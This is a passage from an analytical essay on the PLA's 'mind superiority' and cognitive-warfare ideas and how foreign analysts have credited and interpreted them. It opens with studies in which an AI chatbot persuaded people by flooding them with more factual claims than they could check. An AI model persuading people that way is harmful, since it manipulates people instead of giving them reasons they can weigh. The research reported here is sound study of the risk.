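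The AI was probably more persuasive because it made more factual claims, a very different process from the quiet absorption of images. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers held it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The finding about total claims blurs this distinction, since few people can inspect 37 claims in a quarter of an hour.

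Concealment may still help in a narrower way, when a persuader argues openly but hides the motive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them before. Telling people that the chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect on every issue, by an estimated 2 points or more. Zeng and Shi's example of the Soviet economists fits this pattern better than their example of Hollywood, since economists who write in favour of markets are at least making an argument.

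The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment, AI had raised far more money for charity than canvassers had, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

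The evidence is even weaker outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, notes that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use these systems, but finds no sign of them changing minds on a large scale. This is suggestive at best, because a successful covert operation might leave no sign.

Zeng and Shi's theory depends on wartime conditions, the targeting of political or military elites, and years of exposure to a message. Neither the covert experiment nor the contest with debaters had any of these features. Zeng and Shi's Soviet case depended on an elite, and their American case on decades of films and exchanges, which eight weeks with a chatbot cannot reproduce. War might make people more suspicious of foreign messages, or more open to them if they are frightened and have little other news.

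Repetition might also make up for the fading, but the persuader would have to keep it up while rivals and events counteract it. An effect that is strong at first and mostly gone within a year would be more useful in a short crisis, when a government needs public support for a quick decision, than in the endless contest over values that Zeng and Shi described.

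## How the idea spread in the PLA and how analysts abroad have read it (2015–2026)

By 2015 other PLA writers were using mind superiority to explain the "colour revolutions", protests that brought down governments in countries such as Georgia and Ukraine and that Beijing blames on the West. In April that year Lan Zhouda and Ma Jianguang, researchers at NUDT, published a journal article on cyber warfare "from the perspective of mind superiority" that used these revolutions as its example. On 22 May Li Donghang wrote in *PLA Daily* that China was already in a war for mind superiority. The same year, China's National Defense University issued a strategy textbook that called sites such as Twitter and Facebook the "engine" of revolutions that some countries had launched in others.

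Lan and Ma put Zeng and Shi's word in their title and worked at the same university, so they almost certainly knew the book. The textbook passage expresses the same fear, but its editors could have drawn that fear from the Arab Spring, as Party leaders did. Even a writer who cites Zeng and Shi may only be sourcing a familiar word. Proving influence would mean tracing an order, a manual or a budget to Zeng and Shi's argument, and no foreign analyst seems to have done this.

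The best evidence that the idea spread is that PLA sources cite the 2014 book more than Lu Jixuan's. In 2019 Beauchamp-Mustafaga also listed five PLA bodies whose researchers had "cited" the idea, including the Rocket Force's engineering university and Base 311, the PLA's psychological warfare unit. But the list directly follows a passage on cognitive domain operations and may refer to that concept instead of the book.

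### The 2017 essay

Zhu Xueling and Zeng defined cognitive space in "Mind Control Operations: New Model of Future Wars" (制脑作战), an essay published in the *PLA Daily* on 17 October 2017. Analysts abroad often quote the essay as Zeng's, although Zhu's name comes first.

Zhu and Zeng kept the broad scope of the 2014 book. They wrote that the target was people, the battlefield was all of human society, and the aim was to make another country abandon its own social system and path of development without a fight. But they gave brain science a much larger place. They divided a psychological operation into producing information, transmitting it and making it take effect, and admitted that the last step was the hardest to control. They hoped that brain research would bring new opportunities.

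This emphasis may have come from Zhu, who co-wrote a 2013 article on how the brain responds to emotional faces shown below the threshold of awareness. Other parts of the essay are older. Naganuma takes a definition of cognitive space, as the range of human cognitive activity, from Zeng's solo interview of June 2014. The RAND report *Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2023) quotes nearly the same words from the 2017 essay. Zeng apparently reused the definition in the essay, and Shi may have helped to write it originally. But the essay's argument about brain science can't be counted as Shi's.

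### The 2018 papers

Lei Xiao, one of Zhu's co-authors in 2013, and five other NUDT researchers published an article on technologies for the cognitive domain in August 2018. Some of these technologies would measure an adversary's psychological state, disrupt it, or improve the thinking of one's own side. Others would prepare, deliver or detect subliminal messages, which people take in without noticing.

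Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that the 2014 book also names subliminal messaging as a key technology, which is the closest link between the book and this paper. But NUDT researchers were publishing on subliminal messaging by 2013, and one group proposed using it to instil official values in China's own soldiers. The 2018 team could easily have taken the idea from them rather than from the book. Psychologists have generally found the effects of subliminal messages to be small and brief.

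In October 2018, computer engineers at Base 311 published a paper on equipment for cognitive domain operations. They mentioned Facebook, Twitter and LINE, a messaging app popular in Taiwan, and complained that the PLA had done little research on the technology needed for such platforms. Taiwan held local elections the following month, and its government accused China of interfering. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks Base 311 was probably responsible for disinformation in that campaign and calls the paper solid evidence that the PLA was moving towards real operations.

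It is good evidence of interest inside an operational unit but much weaker evidence about the election, because the engineers were listing what they lacked. Anonymous Taiwanese officials made the link to the interference. They blamed the Strategic Support Force, which was the unit's parent organisation until China broke up the force in 2024.

### "Cognitive domain operations" takes over

Naganuma has found a *PLA Daily* essay from August 2003, two years before the papers with which Beauchamp-Mustafaga's account begins. The essay discusses American network-centric warfare and divides cognitive superiority into perception, knowledge, psychology and decision-making, a division PLA authors still use. The term "cognitive domain operations" seems to have first appeared in the newspaper in about 2015. The PLA could therefore have arrived at its present vocabulary without Zeng and Shi, although they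 helped to make the subject popular.

A *PLA Daily* essay of June 2020 combined the two vocabularies in its headline, "Cognitive Domain Operations Enter the Era of Seizing Mind Superiority". Its author, Guo Yunfei, was president of the PLA's Information Engineering University, which belonged to the same force as Base 311. In the RAND report, Beauchamp-Mustafaga treats the essay as representing the dominant view in that force, but not a consensus.

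Guo used 制脑权 in a narrower sense than Zeng and Shi had. They wrote about whole societies, shared history and ideology, while Guo wrote about acting directly on the brain to influence emotion, judgement and behaviour, and left ideology out. The spread of the term is therefore poor evidence that Zeng and Shi's argument also spread.

Some PLA researchers were sceptical of such ideas. In February 2019 a team at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences attacked the Chinese literature on "neocortical warfare", an American concept of the 1990s that some PLA authors had turned into a plan for interfering with the enemy's brain. The team said that foreign researchers had largely dropped the concept by 2004, and that Chinese researchers took it up in 2005 and used it as an argument without ever studying it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga notes that a commission under China's top military body helped to fund the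 article, so senior officials may have wanted more realistic work. The team still concluded that mind superiority was a concept worth pursuing.

The idea has appeared more slowly in official documents than in essays. Naganuma points out that China's 2019 defence white paper doesn't discuss cognitive domain operations. In October 2022 Xi Jinping called for a greater share of "new-domain" combat forces, and a *PLA Daily* essay the following February included the cognitive domain among the new domains, though Xi had not explicitly done so. In October 2023 the Party committee of China's state broadcaster called for a stronger ability to win "cognitive warfare", which Naganuma describes as a rare public use of the phrase by an official body. The terms still have no settled meanings, and Naganuma counts five for "cognitive space" alone.

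### Defence, then offence

Tsuchiya's Japanese comparison of 2015 was an early foreign reading, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga's 2019 article did more to shape later accounts in English. The article places Zeng and Shi in a defensive phase that ran from 2013 to 2016. This phase followed the early work on commanders' decisions and preceded a third phase, in which PLA authors increasingly wrote about influencing foreign populations, including in peacetime.

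This order fits most of the evidence, and a February 2017 article by three NUDT researchers shows how the change could happen. They warned that foreign ideological infiltration begins with concepts, then immediately urged China to design and spread its own. Someone who believes that America brought down the Soviet Union with ideas has an obvious reason to want to use ideas the same way.

The phases overlap, however, and are best read as changes of emphasis. The 2019 article also describes a Chinese paper of December 2011 on doctoring video to mislead enemy leaders, which is plainly offensive and predates the defensive phase. The 2018 NUDT paper still warned about ideological penetration by other countries.

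In *Minds at War* (2020), Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese military technology, shifted the focus to laboratory research on human enhancement and brain–machine interfaces. She described an NUDT team that had worked on these interfaces for more than 20 years and could steer a robot or a vehicle with brain signals. This work is better evidence of a capability than any essay, but the capability is for controlling machines.

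Kania cited the 2014 book as the one that made the term prominent. She also cited a 2014 article by Shi and Zeng (in that order) on "national cognitive space security" to support a sentence about sapping an enemy's will and manipulating its decisions. She did not cite Shi in either case as an authority on brain implants or brain weapons.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga's RAND report draws on a far wider set of Chinese books, articles and patents, but its research ended in December 2021. It uses the 2014 book mainly for the history of the idea and for the Soviet case. Beauchamp-Mustafaga concludes that most of the new psychological warfare technologies would be unlikely to change China's strategic behaviour fundamentally, even if China perfected them. It is hard to tell whether the most ambitious PLA researchers are in the mainstream or outliers competing for money.

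### What the brain-weapon reading rests on

In 2019 Beauchamp-Mustafaga saw signs that China was already using some weapons of this kind, pointing to American complaints about lasers aimed at pilots and to unexplained illnesses among staff at the US consulate in Guangzhou, which no one had officially blamed on a country. Beauchamp-Mustafaga was more careful in the 2023 report, finding strong evidence that the PLA had laser weapons but could not say whether it intended them for psychological warfare. The report also recounts a Chinese professor's claim, which the Indian army called baseless, that microwaves drove Indian troops off a hilltop in 2020.

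The Washington Times (2025) gave the alarming view at length, and one specialist it interviewed thought China might never need to use its army. The article doesn't cite Zeng or Shi. Its main official evidence is a Pentagon report that mentions "neurocognitive warfare" without elaborating, and a US sanctions notice of December 2021. The notice targeted the Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 related institutes for work that included "purported brain-control weaponry". The newspaper also obtained three PLA reports from 2019. In one, the authors imagine taking over an enemy's way of thinking. The passages from the other two are mostly about another kind of "brain control", in which soldiers steer machines with their own brain signals.

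One sentence has done much to spread this reading. In August 2017 Major General He Fuchu, a vice president of the Academy of Military Science known for work on genomics, predicted that "the human brain will become a new combat space". General He also listed mind superiority among the things an army would need. Three later works quote this one general's prediction. Kania did so in 2020. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025), a literature review, repeats it and thanks Kania for finding the source. *Cognitive Warfare* (2025), by Cheatham, Geyer and colleagues, uses it as an epigraph.

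In *Winning Without Fighting, Revisited*, published in July 2026 by the Italian institute T.wai, Landoni goes further and says that brain-centred ideas have moved from the margins of PLA research towards its centre. Landoni points to a wider network of military universities and laboratories and to public funding, but gives no figures and relies heavily on Kania and the RAND report. Since RAND could not tell mainstream views from outliers, its report can't support so firm a conclusion. Landoni does warn that the boldest claims may not be technically achievable and that speculative concepts are not yet operational capabilities.

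### More ordinary uses

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (*Joint Force Quarterly*, 2025), Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, examined about 370 essays on military theory that the *PLA Daily* published in 2023. The essayists expected AI to change mainly battlefield awareness, command decisions, unmanned weapons and cognitive domain operations. They also worried about biased data, malfunctions, loss of human control and unintended escalation.

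Takagi (2026) extended the analysis to essays from 2024 in a March interview, *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*. The essays mostly discussed practical uses of cognitive domain operations, mainly persuading large numbers of people. Takagi judged that the most ambitious ideas, such as intimidating elites and directly manipulating senior decision-makers, "remain largely theoretical".

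A secret weapons programme would not appear in a newspaper, so Takagi's count can't rule one out. But many of the alarming quotations come from the same newspaper, and anyone who relies on them has to take its other essays seriously too. Hundreds of essays are a better guide to what PLA authors usually discuss than a few striking sentences. By this count, current PLA writing is closer to the 2014 book than to Guo's essay, since Zeng and Shi were mostly concerned with mass persuasion.

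Naganuma, writing in December 2025, reads PLA authors similarly but thinks the theory has already been put into practice. The main example is the August 2022 visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. Taiwan's defence ministry counted 272 items of disputed information from the Chinese side between 1 August and midday on 8 August. Only 31 came before China's military exercises began on 4 August. Of the 272, 130 were aimed at the morale of soldiers and civilians, 91 at creating an expectation of unification by force, and 51 at the government's authority.

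The figures suggest that China, or people sympathetic to it, combined propaganda with military pressure. But the figures come from one side of the dispute, many of the messages came from anonymous accounts, and there is no measure of whether anyone's morale fell. The messages resemble PLA essays, but that doesn't prove the senders were following them, since armies spread rumours during crises long before they had a theory of the cognitive domain. Naganuma also reports doubts inside the PLA about brain science, including a 2021 essay that considered it unlikely to have military uses soon.

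### How Shi drops out

The foreign literature is less careful about authors than about weapons.

| Text | Names on it | How later accounts credit it |
|---|---|---|
| *Mind Superiority*, January 2014 | Zeng, Shi | Kania names both; Naganuma mentions only Zeng; Darbey gives a publisher and no author |
| Article on national cognitive space security, 2014 | Shi, Zeng | Kania names both, in that order |
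| "Mind Control Operations", October 2017 | Zhu, Zeng | Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2019) credits Zeng in the text and both in a note |

The mistakes usually begin when an analyst gives both names in a footnote but only the senior one in the main text, and the next writer copies the main text. Darbey credits "national cognitive security" to Zeng alone, which is harder to explain because the article Darbey cites for the book names both Zeng and Shi in its main text.

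The RAND report correctly introduces the 2017 essay as co-written, but then repeatedly writes "Zeng argues". One passage cites both that essay and the 2014 book for views on strategy that it attributes to Zeng alone, so readers can't tell which ideas appeared under Shi's name. Adding Shi's name wherever an analyst writes "Zeng" would be just as wrong, because it would credit Shi instead of Zhu with the 2017 argument about brain science.

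### What signed essays can prove

A signed essay shows that its author was willing to argue a position and an editor was willing to print it, but not that commanders agreed, that anyone paid for the equipment, or that the equipment works. Researchers also have reasons to exaggerate, since a new domain of war can bring new posts and grants. Kania found no official definition of mind superiority and thought it unlikely to be doctrine. As of 2024, the PLA had not even released official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized war, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

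The usual reply is that official documents are not much better. Analysts at CSET have argued that high-level plans are poor indicators of how AI develops in practice, and they recommend also reading what PLA officers write. Kania adds that Chinese military concepts often begin with a prominent researcher, are then widely debated, and may eventually enter official planning.

This is a good reason to take the literature seriously, especially where the author works in a unit that would carry out the operations. A paper by Base 311's engineers about the tools they lack is better evidence of the PLA's intentions than another essay on winning without fighting. Wide citation also matters, because officers who keep encountering an idea may plan around it even if it never becomes doctrine.

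They may also plan around it even if it is false. Beauchamp-Mustafaga thinks the most dangerous outcome is that Chinese leaders might wrongly believe they can predict or steer an adversary's decisions, and so take risks in a crisis that they would otherwise avoid.
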